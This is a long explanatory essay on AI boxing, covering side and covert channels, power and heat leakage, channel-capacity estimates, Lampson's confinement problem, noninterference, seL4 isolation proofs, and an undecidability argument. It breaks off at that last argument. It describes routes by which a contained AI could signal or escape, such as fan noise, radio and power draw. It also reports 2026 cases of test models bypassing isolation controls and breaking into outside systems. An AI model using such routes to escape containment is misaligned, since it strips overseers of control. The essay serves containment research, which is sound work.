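# Whether an AI can be kept without effectors on the world: side channels, hardware side effects and the limits of physical containment

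## What it means for an AI to have no effectors

AI boxing, or AI containment, means running an AI with no outside interaction, or as little as its builders can manage. Researchers have discussed it since at least the early 1990s as a safety measure for systems more capable than people. Even if nobody can be sure what such a system would do, its builders can limit what it is able to do. In the simplest version, they put the AI on a computer with no robot arms, network connection or other way of acting, and read its answers off a screen.

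The usual reply to the claim that an AI has no effectors is that a running computer already acts on its surroundings by drawing current, getting warm, humming and giving off radio waves. People who make this reply often add that evolutionary searches on real chips have produced circuits that worked by physical effects nobody had planned. How much all this proves is disputed, partly because "no effectors" can mean at least three things.

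### The vocabulary

An effector is any part or process through which a system changes the world outside it. Examples include a robot arm, a valve, a loudspeaker, and a brokerage account that a program can use to buy shares.

Suppose an AI runs on a computer in a locked room, which serves as its box. The computer has a screen, a keyboard and a power cable that runs to a wall socket, but no network cable or wireless card. Once a day an operator unlocks the door, types a question, reads the answer and leaves.

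An air gap means that the computer has no connection to any other. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) survey ways of testing a system with human-level general intelligence and unknown motives. They point out that an air gap reduces the number of paths in and out but does not protect the test hardware or test data from tampering. It is also harder to maintain than it looks, because developers may create a connection to get around a technical problem. A program could also reach outside observers by radio if it adjusted the details of its computation. Technology for suppressing such emissions exists, but its use is mainly military.

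The screen is an output channel that the builders meant the system to use. It can carry more than they meant, since, as Babcock and colleagues note, a system that produces images might hide messages in them. A side channel, by contrast, is a physical by-product of computation, such as timing, power draw or radio emission, that reveals something about the computation even if nothing in the room is trying to communicate. For example, when the processor works hard, it heats up and the cooling fan speeds up, so someone listening from the corridor could tell a hard question from an easy one.

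Now suppose the AI deliberately alternates heavy and light work so that changes in the fan's speed spell out letters. The physics is the same as before, but the hum is now a covert channel, an unplanned path that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. IAI's *The AI containment problem*, an article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives nearly the same example, in which an AI controls its processor's fan to send hidden signals in Morse code.

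A message in fan noise has no further effect unless something picks it up. The receiver is the person, device or process outside the box that responds to what comes out of it. The operator is the intended receiver for the screen. For fan noise, the receiver might be an accomplice in the corridor or a microphone in somebody's phone, or there might be none. Computer security analysts can often assume there is a receiver, because they are defending against an attacker who is listening. A boxed AI may have no such listener, so anyone who argues that it could get out by sound or radio has to identify who or what would receive the signal.

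### Three claims that sound alike

When people say that a boxed AI "can't do anything", they may mean that it has no limbs, that it has no planned outputs, or that nothing it does changes anything outside the box.

The weakest claim is that the AI has no limbs, meaning that nobody has attached an arm, a wheel or a weapon to it. This is true of the computer in the locked room, but also of a trading program on a bank's servers, which can move a great deal of money. Some descriptions of boxing go only a little further. The first item in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry by Bloom and Multicore that lists the proposals, is physical isolation together with "zero control of any machinery".

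An AI with no planned outputs is stranger than the trading program or the locked-room computer. Both of those have planned outputs, since even the locked-room computer has a screen that somebody installed for it to use. The builders could remove the screen, but then nobody could consult the machine. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about superintelligence, includes the point that an AI must interact with the world to be useful. Practical proposals for an AI with "no outputs" therefore tend to keep one narrow output.

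An AI has no effectors in the strict sense only if its operation changes nothing outside it. A computer without a screen still runs a fan, gives off heat and draws electricity, and if any of these varies with the computation, even faintly, the strict claim is false. An AI that meets the strict definition has no limbs and no working outputs, but an AI can lack both and still affect the outside world. Much of the confidence in boxing comes from confusing these claims. People establish that the AI has no arms and only one limited text channel, then reason as though nothing could leave the room.

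The opposite mistake is to treat any physical side effect as evidence of danger. A wall warmed by the computer counts as an effector by definition, so it is enough to refute the strict claim that the AI has none, but it is very little evidence of danger. For the AI to make use of the warmth, it would have to vary it in a controlled way, and some receiver would have to react to the variation with consequences that mattered. Similarly, detecting radio waves from a computer shows that the box leaks, but it takes separate evidence to show that anything harmful could get out that way.

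Whether an AI has effectors also depends on where one draws the boundary, which might be the room, the computer's metal case or, where several programs share a machine, a single program. A small delay in the processor's memory never leaves the case, so it is an internal event if the boundary is the room or the case. If the boundary is the program, the delay is an external effect, and a second program on the same chip could receive it as a signal. Babcock and colleagues therefore say that a good container should have no side channels between experiments that share hardware.

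### From confining programs to boxing an AI

Computer scientists studied this problem long before any AI was capable enough to need containment. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading files it doesn't need, but it is harder to stop the program from leaking the data it does need, and the customer will usually see no sign of the leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem".

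Lampson's examples range from the obvious to the obscure. The program might write the data to a file in its owner's directory, send the owner's process a message, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It might open and close a file in a pattern, which a second program could read one bit at a time by repeatedly testing whether the file is free. Or it might vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, which slightly changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program could measure the change. This last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observed that suitable coding would still get a message through reliably as long as the program had any effect on the machine's speed.

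He sorted the paths into three kinds: storage, such as files that one program writes and another reads; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, such as the load on the system, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". He set out conditions under which confinement would hold, and thought it might be feasible to meet them, though doing so would take considerable resources.

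In all these examples the receiver is the program's owner or a process on the same machine, and the physical surroundings play no part. Later teaching of the paper includes them. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list power consumption alongside system load and file locks, and a power cable leaves the room. Applying the idea to a dangerous AI changes it in two more respects. Lampson wanted to keep a secret, so the harm was information reaching the owner, whereas the worry about an AI covers any influence, including effects that carry no message. Lampson's program also had an accomplice waiting for the data, while a boxed AI might have to find or create one.

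By 1993, the engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called such confinement intrinsically impractical in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He asked his audience to imagine being held captive in their own homes, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The masters would do about half a minute's worth of thinking in each year of the prisoner's life. Vinge supposed that, given some years, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. This objection applies even if no signal escapes through heat or radio, because the weakness lies in the machine's intended output and the people who act on it.

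Researchers later proposed many designs for boxes. Bloom and Multicore list, among others, periodic resets of the AI's memory, running parts of the program in encrypted form, a simulated world where bad intentions would show first, and an "oracle" that only answers questions. Yampolskiy, who applied Lampson's vocabulary to AI, thought long-term confinement was unlikely to succeed and hoped only that his own protocol would buy researchers a little time.

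An influential classification in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape its goals. The first group includes boxing, incentives, deliberate handicaps, and tripwires that shut the system down at signs of trouble. A table in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) condenses Bostrom's two kinds of boxing to "physical or informational containment, limiting sensors and actuators", where "actuator" is another word for effector.

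A longer account of Bostrom's chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes physical containment as placing the AI in a container and removing robotic arms and any other device that would let it break out. Bostrom saw that this is not enough, because an AI could generate radio waves by shuffling electrons inside its processor and use them to manipulate devices elsewhere. The builders might therefore need a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that weakens radio waves passing through it. One of his tripwires is a ring of detectors around the box to catch such attempts. He thought physical containment was simple and had no great objection to it, but he worried that it would have subtle vulnerabilities of this sort that designers had not noticed, and that the box would make them feel safer than they were.

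Informational containment restricts what information enters and leaves the AI. At the extreme, questions reach the AI by teletype and it may answer only yes or no. Bostrom was sceptical of this approach too, since a human gatekeeper can be manipulated, though he allowed that a yes or no leaves little room for manipulation. In the locked room, physical containment consists of the bare walls, the missing network card and possibly a metal enclosure to block radio signals. Informational containment is the rule about what the operator may type and read. Both can be used at once, but IEET reports that Bostrom still considered a perfectly isolated system virtually impossible, because any interaction with a human compromises the isolation.

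The short remark about radio, as IEET relays it, includes no range, data rate or particular device at the other end. It is a good reason to think that a designer who removes only the limbs has overlooked something, but it does not show how far an AI could get with what remains.

Boxing became a practical matter for the largest AI developers in 2026. That July, models under test at OpenAI bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In October the company announced that it had removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models and built them an "offline world" of stored web pages, ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports. Anthropic restricted live access in its internal evaluations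 the same month, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. None of these measures physically isolated a frontier model. OpenAI still kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the July incident, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports remarks by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who said a true air gap would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost.

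## The argument from physics that every running computer acts on its surroundings

Bostrom's remark about radio waves is one case of a more general argument, which doesn't depend on radio or any other particular emission:

1. A running computer exchanges energy with its surroundings.
2. The amount and timing of that exchange depend on what the computer computes.
3. The program determines what the computer computes.
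4. So the program can vary the computer's surroundings.

If the argument works, no running AI is without effectors in the strict sense. For such an AI to be dangerous, two further premises must hold:

5. Something outside the box responds to the variation in a way that matters.
6. The program knows, or can learn, which variation has which result.

IEET divides an AI into a sensor, a processor and an actuator. A builder then boxes the AI by restricting the sensor and the actuator. Steps 1 to 4 amount to the claim that the processor is also an actuator. Defenders of boxing can accept this. Arbital's reference entry *Boxed AI* describes boxed systems as having "extremely restricted manipulable channels of causal interaction" with the outside. By that standard, a wall warmed by the computer counts as a channel only if the AI can use it to steer something.

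### The least heat a computer can give off

The computers people build clearly exchange energy with their surroundings. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023), a simulation study of one basic logic gate, starts from the observation that all real computers need energy and release most of it as heat. Whether computers must lose energy this way is a harder question. According to *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023), researchers in the 1950s assumed that every logic operation must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that the unavoidable dissipation comes from deleting information, not from computing as such.

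To erase a bit is to put a memory cell into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. Beforehand the cell might be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures how uncertain its state is, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T, that means heat of at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the bound comes to

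1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

A machine that erased a billion billion bits every second would have to give off only about three thousandths of a watt of heat.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching a single gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the bound. Sending one bit off the chip can take over a billion times the bound. Some of the extra energy is needed for reliability, because a bit stored with barely more energy than the surrounding thermal noise would keep flipping by accident. Chips also have to charge and discharge long internal wires, and some current leaks through transistors even when nothing is switching. Conventional circuits discharge quickly, which loses most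 of the stored energy as heat. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips of this kind could become about two hundred times more efficient than those of 2023 before reaching their limits. Even then, each simple arithmetic operation would use tens of thousands of times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

Reversible computing is an attempt to avoid the heat released by erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and produces one. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. Landauer saw that a larger gate can do the same job without the loss. The modern version, the Toffoli gate, takes in three bits and puts out three, flipping the third only if the other two are both 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. A computer made entirely of such gates would erase nothing as it worked, so Landauer's bound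 would set no minimum on its heat. In principle, it could give off as little heat as its builders liked if it ran slowly enough.

So physics does not strictly require a computation to give off heat, which leaves a real but narrow gap in the argument. A gate that is reversible in theory can still lose energy through leakage and resistance in the hardware, and the computer must eventually erase old results from memory to make room for new ones. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimates because they would require substantially different chips. The first step of the argument holds by a huge margin for any AI that exists today.

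### How the computation shows in the power draw

The heat released by an operation also depends on the data. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, modelled the memory cells that computers use for working data. In one common type, a small capacitor holds charge for a 1 and none for a 0. When the circuit erases the cell in the usual abrupt way, a cell that held a 1 discharges and gives off, on average, half its capacitance times the voltage squared, while a cell that held a 0 gives off no heat on average. At one of the low voltages they simulated, the heat from erasing a 1 works out at about 45 kT, some 65 times Landauer's bound. That is still too little for a thermometer on the outside of a computer to detect from a single erasure.

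At the other end of the scale, the dependence is large enough to worry power companies. When thousands of processors train an AI together, they all compute, then all pause to exchange results, then compute again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 processor falls by about 80 per cent almost instantly at each pause. A job using 50,000 of them might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. The effect can be visible far outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes how Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found a rhythm of about 0.4 cycles per second in a year of precise grid measurements. The rhythm came from computing work cycling up and down, though it first looked like an instability in the grid.

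Some information about the computation reaches an observer at the grid connection, but most of it is lost on the way. Cheerla notes that measurements there often do not show why the power changed, because a cut in computing work can look identical to a switch to backup supply.

A program, if the term includes the data it works on, almost trivially determines what the computer computes. But the program and the AI are not always the same thing. In the training runs that Jensen and colleagues describe, the swings in power draw come from a schedule that engineers wrote, and the model being trained does not set their timing. A typical language model also does much the same arithmetic for each word it produces, so it influences the power draw mostly through how much it writes and, more faintly, through which numbers pass through the circuits. An AI allowed to write and run its own code has far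 more control, because it can alternate heavy work with idleness, as the program in Lampson's paper could. Every AI can therefore vary its surroundings in the sense that they depend on what it does, but how finely it could control them depends on what its operators let it run.

### Energy can leave without information

The main reply to the argument is that the energy a computer must release need not carry information about what it computes. Suppose engineers build a computer that draws exactly ten kilowatts at every moment, whether it is busy or idle. Somebody who measures the ten kilowatts of heat flowing out of it learns only that the machine is switched on. Information about a computation gets out only if a different computation would have changed the surroundings in a different way, and a steady flow of heat, however large, doesn't meet that condition.

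The reply leaves the first step alone and attacks the second, by treating the link between computation and power draw as something engineers can remove. Their existing tools for protecting the grid show how far they might get. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that puts a filter and a battery between a rack of processors and its power supply. When the rack's power suddenly drops by 80 per cent, the battery starts charging and takes up the difference, so that the draw from outside declines gradually over thirty seconds or more. If R is the power the rack uses and G is the power it takes from outside, their rule for the battery works out to

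dG/dt = β(R − G),

where β sets how fast the outside draw may change. G always drifts towards R, at a speed proportional to the gap between them. Take β as 0.1 per second, for illustration. A swing in R that repeats every second then reaches the outside at less than 2 per cent of its original size, but one that repeats every ten minutes gets through at over 99 per cent. A bigger battery would only move the problem to longer periods. If a computer does less work for a month, either it draws less energy that month or something else uses up the difference.

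The builders can have something else use the power that the computer's real work leaves unused. Jensen and colleagues describe an existing technique that fills idle moments with pointless arithmetic to keep the power draw high. They dislike it because it wastes energy and depends on software reacting in time. Someone building a box for a dangerous AI might not mind the waste, but every brief mismatch between the real work and the filler would still change the power draw measured outside the box. Containment would also require a much stricter limit on these changes than the grid does. According to Cheerla, one American utility, Southern Company, lets a facility's power vary by up to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, which may be harmless to generators but could be read by anyone with a meter.

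Things other than total power also vary. If the filler work runs on a different chip from the real work, the total stays the same, but the heat comes from a different spot and the current flows through different wires, which changes the magnetic field and radio emission around them. Builders would have to even out or block each of these separately. The reply is right that giving off energy does not entail giving off information, so the fact that computers get hot does not by itself show that they leak. But nobody can build the machine it describes perfectly, and the imperfections leave a signal of some size.

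### What a very weak signal can carry

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave a formula for how much a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency range, in hertz), and S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. Suppose an unshielded computer emits a radio signal that is 1 megahertz wide and exactly as strong as the noise at the receiver. Then S/N is 1, and the capacity, B log₂(1 + S/N), is a million bits per second.

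If the builders add shielding that weakens the signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, S/N falls to 10⁻¹⁰. For numbers this small, log₂(1 + S/N) is very nearly 1.44 times S/N, so the capacity is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ bits per second, or roughly 12 bits a day.

Twelve bits can pick out one of 4,096 messages agreed in advance, which is more than enough for an accomplice who only needs to know when to act. In a year the channel could carry about as much text as a short paragraph. Sending a terabyte, a plausible size for a large model's stored parameters, would take more than a billion years. Another 100 decibels of shielding would reduce the rate to about one bit every two million years. The formula gives a capacity above zero as long as any signal gets through, but that capacity can be far too small to matter.

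The calculation makes assumptions that mostly favour the AI. It treats the noise as Gaussian (random in the way thermal noise is) and equally strong across the whole band, and it assumes that the shielding doesn't change the noise at the receiver. It also assumes that the sender always transmits at full strength, and that the receiver is in the right place, listens on the right frequencies and knows the code. Capacity is an upper limit, which real senders approach only by spreading each message over a very long transmission. For these reasons, an actual leak through the same shield would probably be slower. But the figure covers only one channel, and a computer may have several. A gap around a cable could also let through far more than the shielding's nominal rating suggests.

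### What would have to respond, and how the AI would know

Without a receiver, the 12 bits a day reach no one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think boxing will fail, grant in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (If Anyone Builds It) that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. The computers would still warm the concrete, but their point is that this would have no further consequences.

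A receiver can react to a physical change without understanding a message, though. On 22 July 2026, after a single fault on a power line in the eastern United States, data centres switched about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup supply. Cheerla reports that the first sites to switch pushed up the voltage on the network, which made protective equipment at other sites switch too, although nobody had sent a signal. A line fault caused the incident, not a program, so it is evidence only that such receivers exist. A computer in a locked room draws a few kilowatts at most, too little to disturb a regional grid directly. For a small machine's emissions to matter, something else has to supply the power and reach, such as a person who acts on a message or a device that a weak signal can trigger.

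The AI would also have to know what to send. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general result about this. They measure control by how much a controller reduces the uncertainty (entropy) about the state of some system, and compare a controller that acts blindly with one that observes the system first. Their theorem is

ΔH(observing) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I,

where each ΔH is a reduction in uncertainty and I is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit of observation thus buys at most one extra bit of control. In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely and the controller can't see which one the system is in, neither action makes the result any more predictable. After learning one bit, the controller can put the system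 into state 0 every time.

An AI that varies its fan speed without ever finding out what happens is like the blind controller. It can disturb things outside but will have difficulty steering them. Feedback isn't always necessary, because some actions lead to the same result from any starting point. Cutting the power, for example, leaves a room dark whether the lamps were on or off. The AI in the locked room may also get some feedback. If the operator mentions that the fan was loud yesterday, the AI learns something about which of its effects reach people.

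In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Shovelain and Mckernon use the theorem to propose a way to contain an AI. If even the simplest escape requires a certain number of bits about the outside world, and the AI's builders keep it below that number, then it cannot escape however intelligent it is. They discuss a counterexample from the researcher John Wentworth in which a short password unlocks a long message, so that observing a few bits brings an enormous gain. They answer that the password helps only by giving access to more information, which the box would also withhold.

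That answer seems fair for a box that really does withhold it. But their count includes training data, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has already taken in a great deal about computers, radios, power supplies and people. It may lack only local details, such as what is in the next room. They also admit that inputs are hard to limit, since nearby voices or magnetic fields could subtly affect the image from even a crude camera. The theorem also doesn't limit how much harm each bit can do, and a single well-chosen bit is enough to open a connected valve.

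### The appeal to unknown physics

Even if every calculation so far is correct, a superhuman AI might use physics we don't know about. Shovelain and Mckernon allow that even an AI thrown into a black hole might find some unknown way to send information out.

People who raise this objection often conflate two possibilities. One is that an AI might find an unexpected use for known physics, such as an emission that the builders understood in general but forgot to block. This is a serious concern, and Bostrom's radio example illustrates it. A Shannon calculation can't account for a channel that nobody thought to include. The other is that the AI might discover an effect missing from current physics. The argument for this possibility is that physics is incomplete, and any proof that a box is secure holds only within a theory that might be wrong. An AI much better at physics than any human would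 be more likely to find where that theory fails.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI could act on its surroundings through an undiscovered physical effect. Chips run at about a volt and at everyday temperatures, conditions that physicists have tested very thoroughly, and billions are in use. An AI with no laboratory would have to discover the effect using only its own circuits and what it had read. Something outside would then have to respond to the effect, even though nobody had built a detector for it. If ordinary matter responded strongly enough to matter, sensitive laboratory instruments would probably have picked up the effect already.

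Evidence could count for or against a version of the claim that specifies an effect and its strength and range. A repeatable effect in ordinary electronics that current theory couldn't explain would support it. So would information found outside a box after experimenters had closed and monitored every known path, although they should first suspect an ordinary path they had overlooked. Failed searches for such an effect would count against the claim by limiting how strong the effect could be. No experiment could refute the general version, that some unknown effect might exist. That version is a reason to give any box a small chance of failing for causes nobody can list, and perhaps a larger chance the more capable the AI is. But it applies equally to every design, so it cannot help a builder choose between them.

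## What mathematical results prove about perfect isolation

Engineers can search a box for leaks, find none, and still have missed one. A proof could give more assurance because it covers every case at once. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to define program isolation exactly and then prove that a real system achieves it, with partial success. However, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues from a theorem that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI with certainty.

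### Lampson's conditions for confinement

The simplest rule Lampson considered was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. This would be enough to confine the program, but he thought it impractical because even an ordinary program relies on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and processor time. He therefore allowed calls to a supervisor that the customer trusts, and added two conditions.

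The first condition, masking, is that the caller must determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This includes the amount of the bill, which the customer can calculate from published rates. The service can refuse the job, as with purchase orders. The second condition, enforcement, is that the supervisor must make the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified. To match a specified pattern of disk use, for example, the supervisor may have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk reads. The imaginary computer that draws exactly ten kilowatts whether busy or idle would meet both conditions for its power cable.

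Lampson accepted that enforcement might require a lot of resources, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit the capacity of the covert channels. Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channel seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007).

A bigger difficulty is that a supervisor can mask only the channels its designers know about. Lampson thought there were finitely many channels, but probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. To make his case that confinement is feasible, he assumed for the sake of argument that his own short list of examples was complete.

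Lampson's conditions also fit a boxed AI less well than they fit a billing program. Lampson doesn't count the program's results as a leak, because the customer wants them. But the person who reads a dangerous AI's results is one of the people the box should protect. The operator can't mask the answer by fixing it in advance, because that would require already knowing it. At best, the conditions cover everything that leaves the box except the answer.

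### Noninterference

Lampson described confinement informally. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition precise enough to use in a proof. They model a system as a machine with a set of possible states. Users, who may be people or programs, issue commands that change the state, and each user sees output that depends on the state.

Let G be the group whose influence the designers want to block, and G′ the group they want to protect. Let w be any sequence of commands from any of the users, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the sequence w. Then G does not interfere with G′ if

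view(u, w) = view(u, P(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In words, the protected users see exactly what they would have seen if the others had done nothing.

Lampson's file trick fails this test. An outsider who tries to open a file gets an error if a confined program has already opened it, but gets no error if the program's command is deleted from the sequence. Because the outsider sees different results, the program interferes with the outsider, even if it wasn't using the file to send a message.

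Noninterference is a good match for the strict claim that an AI has no effectors because it rules out influence of any kind, not just the leaking of secrets. The definition also doesn't depend on how clever the program is, since its equation must hold for every sequence of commands, including the best one a superhuman AI could find.

But the equation covers only the outputs included in the model. Goguen and Meseguer say that users can presumably also get information in other ways, outside the system, which they do not attempt to describe. They divide securing a system into four stages: finding out what its users need, stating that need formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They say that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

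The AI in the locked room would also fail the test with respect to its operator, who has to see its answers. A designer can write a policy that permits this flow and forbids all others, but proving that the system follows the policy does not limit what the answers lead the operator to do.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof of this kind for working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal operating system core that shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference between partitions, the compartments into which the kernel divides the computer. They assumed that all the programs in the partitions are malicious and work together, and that whoever wrote them knows the code of the whole system, including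 the kernel.

Murray and colleagues could not use the 1982 definition as it stood. seL4 gives each partition fixed turns on the processor, so every partition can work out when the others ran, and deleting a partition's commands would not delete its turns. They instead proved a variant called nonleakage, which allows partition A to learn that another partition had a turn, but not what that partition did during it. Nonleakage compares two copies of the computer that differ only in something A may not learn. It holds if A's contents are still identical in both copies after they have run for the same number of steps.

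The proof shows that no single step can create a difference in A that the policy forbids, and applying this step by step extends the result to runs of any length. It concerns an abstract specification of the kernel, but an earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code behaves only as the specification allows, so the result carries over to the code. Proof-checking software verified every step of the reasoning.

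The work revealed channels that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. A program in seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a token called a capability. The kernel removes an object when the last capability to it is deleted. A partition that deleted its own capability could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such capability, stored where no partition can reach it, so that no partition's copy is ever the last. Lampson feared that nobody would think to list leaks of this kind. The attempt at a proof exposed this one because the theorem could not be proved while the channel was open.

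The theorem also depends on assumptions, which in 2013 included that the compiler, the hardware, several hundred lines of assembly code and the start-up code all worked correctly, and that the partitions were configured properly. Devices could not write directly to memory, and all interrupts except the timer's had to be off. Programs could have no source of information beyond the registers and memory in the model. The intended setting was a computer with one processor and trusted hardware, in a physically secure place. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some types of processor, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists most of the other assumptions.

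The kernel's record shows how much these assumptions matter in practice. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. Over the same period, small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including code that rests on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the project's own account, but one would expect a proof to rule out the errors it covers and leave errors in the parts it assumed to be correct.

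### Timing, and the work on time protection

The 2013 proof models time only in ticks of the system timer, so it doesn't cover leaks that depend on finer timing. Murray and colleagues identified two such leaks. A partition can slightly overrun its turn by making a request to the kernel just before the turn ends. Partitions also share caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, so one partition can slow another by displacing its data. They thought nobody could fully guarantee the absence of such channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the most anyone could hope for was to reduce the channels' capacity.

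In *Time Protection* (2018), Qian Ge and co-authors argued that an operating system should prevent timing leaks as systematically as it prevents programs from reading each other's memory. Their version of seL4 gives each partition its own region of the larger caches. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel wipes the state it can't divide, then waits until a fixed moment so that the duration of the wipe doesn't leak information. This design applies Lampson's masking and enforcement to timing. On the mainstream processors they tried, some hidden state survived the wipe because the chip had no instruction to clear it. Other researchers later added such an instruction to an open-source processor.

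Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, set out to prove that this design prevents timing leaks. Nobody can predict which memory addresses a modern processor will touch, or in what order, because manufacturers leave those details unspecified. Buckley and colleagues therefore tracked every address that the kernel might touch during a partition's turn. They proved that if these addresses always stay inside the partition's region and the kernel switches between partitions correctly, no secret reaches another partition through the timing effects in their model.

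Buckley and colleagues found a flaw in one of the original countermeasures while formalising the design. Ge's team had tried to put some shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. Buckley's team concluded that ordinary reads and writes cannot reliably do this without knowing exactly how the chip decides what to discard, which manufacturers rarely publish. They also tested their system with a sender that either made a particular kernel request or did nothing, and a receiver that timed the same request. The channel carried about 0.0096 bits per attempt when the partitions shared a copy of the kernel, but when each had its own copy, the team could not distinguish the result from sampling error.

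The theorem is conditional, and in 2023 the team had not yet shown that seL4's actual code satisfies the condition. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, a student thesis (Liang, 2025), describes ongoing work to extend the proof to the C code. The result also covers only a single processor core and requires hardware that meets a contract about timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) had likewise claimed that a proof was possible only for hardware that meets such a contract. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's design has no timing effects beyond those a written contract allows. If all these results could be combined, they would give a strong guarantee against timing leaks between programs on one machine.

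These proofs would give no guarantee about physical channels. Buckley and colleagues list temperature, power draw, electromagnetic emissions and sound, but leave them out of scope because exploiting them generally requires physical access or at least proximity. That is reasonable for an operating system whose attacker is a program on the same computer, but the dispute over an AI in a locked room is about these channels.

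### A proof concerns a model

Every one of these theorems has the form "any machine that behaves like this model has this property". Mathematics can't settle whether the computer in the room behaves like the model, and the theorem doesn't cover any effect the model leaves out, even if software has checked the proof. seL4's maintainers say that their confidentiality proof assumes the model contains every relevant information channel, that they know it doesn't, and that proofs of this kind "can never be absolute".

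The missing effect can be ordinary. Murray and colleagues imagine someone adapting seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the kernel fails to clear them when it switches partitions, one program can leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because the registers do not appear in it.

Researchers can extend a model once they know what is missing, as they did in the work on time protection. In principle they could add heat or radio as well, but an exact equation like Goguen and Meseguer's would then be the wrong goal, because a power draw is never perfectly constant in the way that a program's output can be exactly the same. A realistic theorem would instead limit how many bits per day the power draw can carry, which is Lampson's less demanding alternative of limiting capacity. It would be only as good as the measurements of the filter,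 the shielding and the noise on which it was based.

### The argument that containment is undecidable

The seL4 proofs are attempts to establish isolation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al.) argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can compute.

They start from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can always tell which. If there were one, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Alfonseca and his co-authors transfer this result to harm:

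1. Suppose a perfect test for harm exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody in itself, so the new program is harmful exactly when T halts on I.
4. Applying the test to the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect test for harm.

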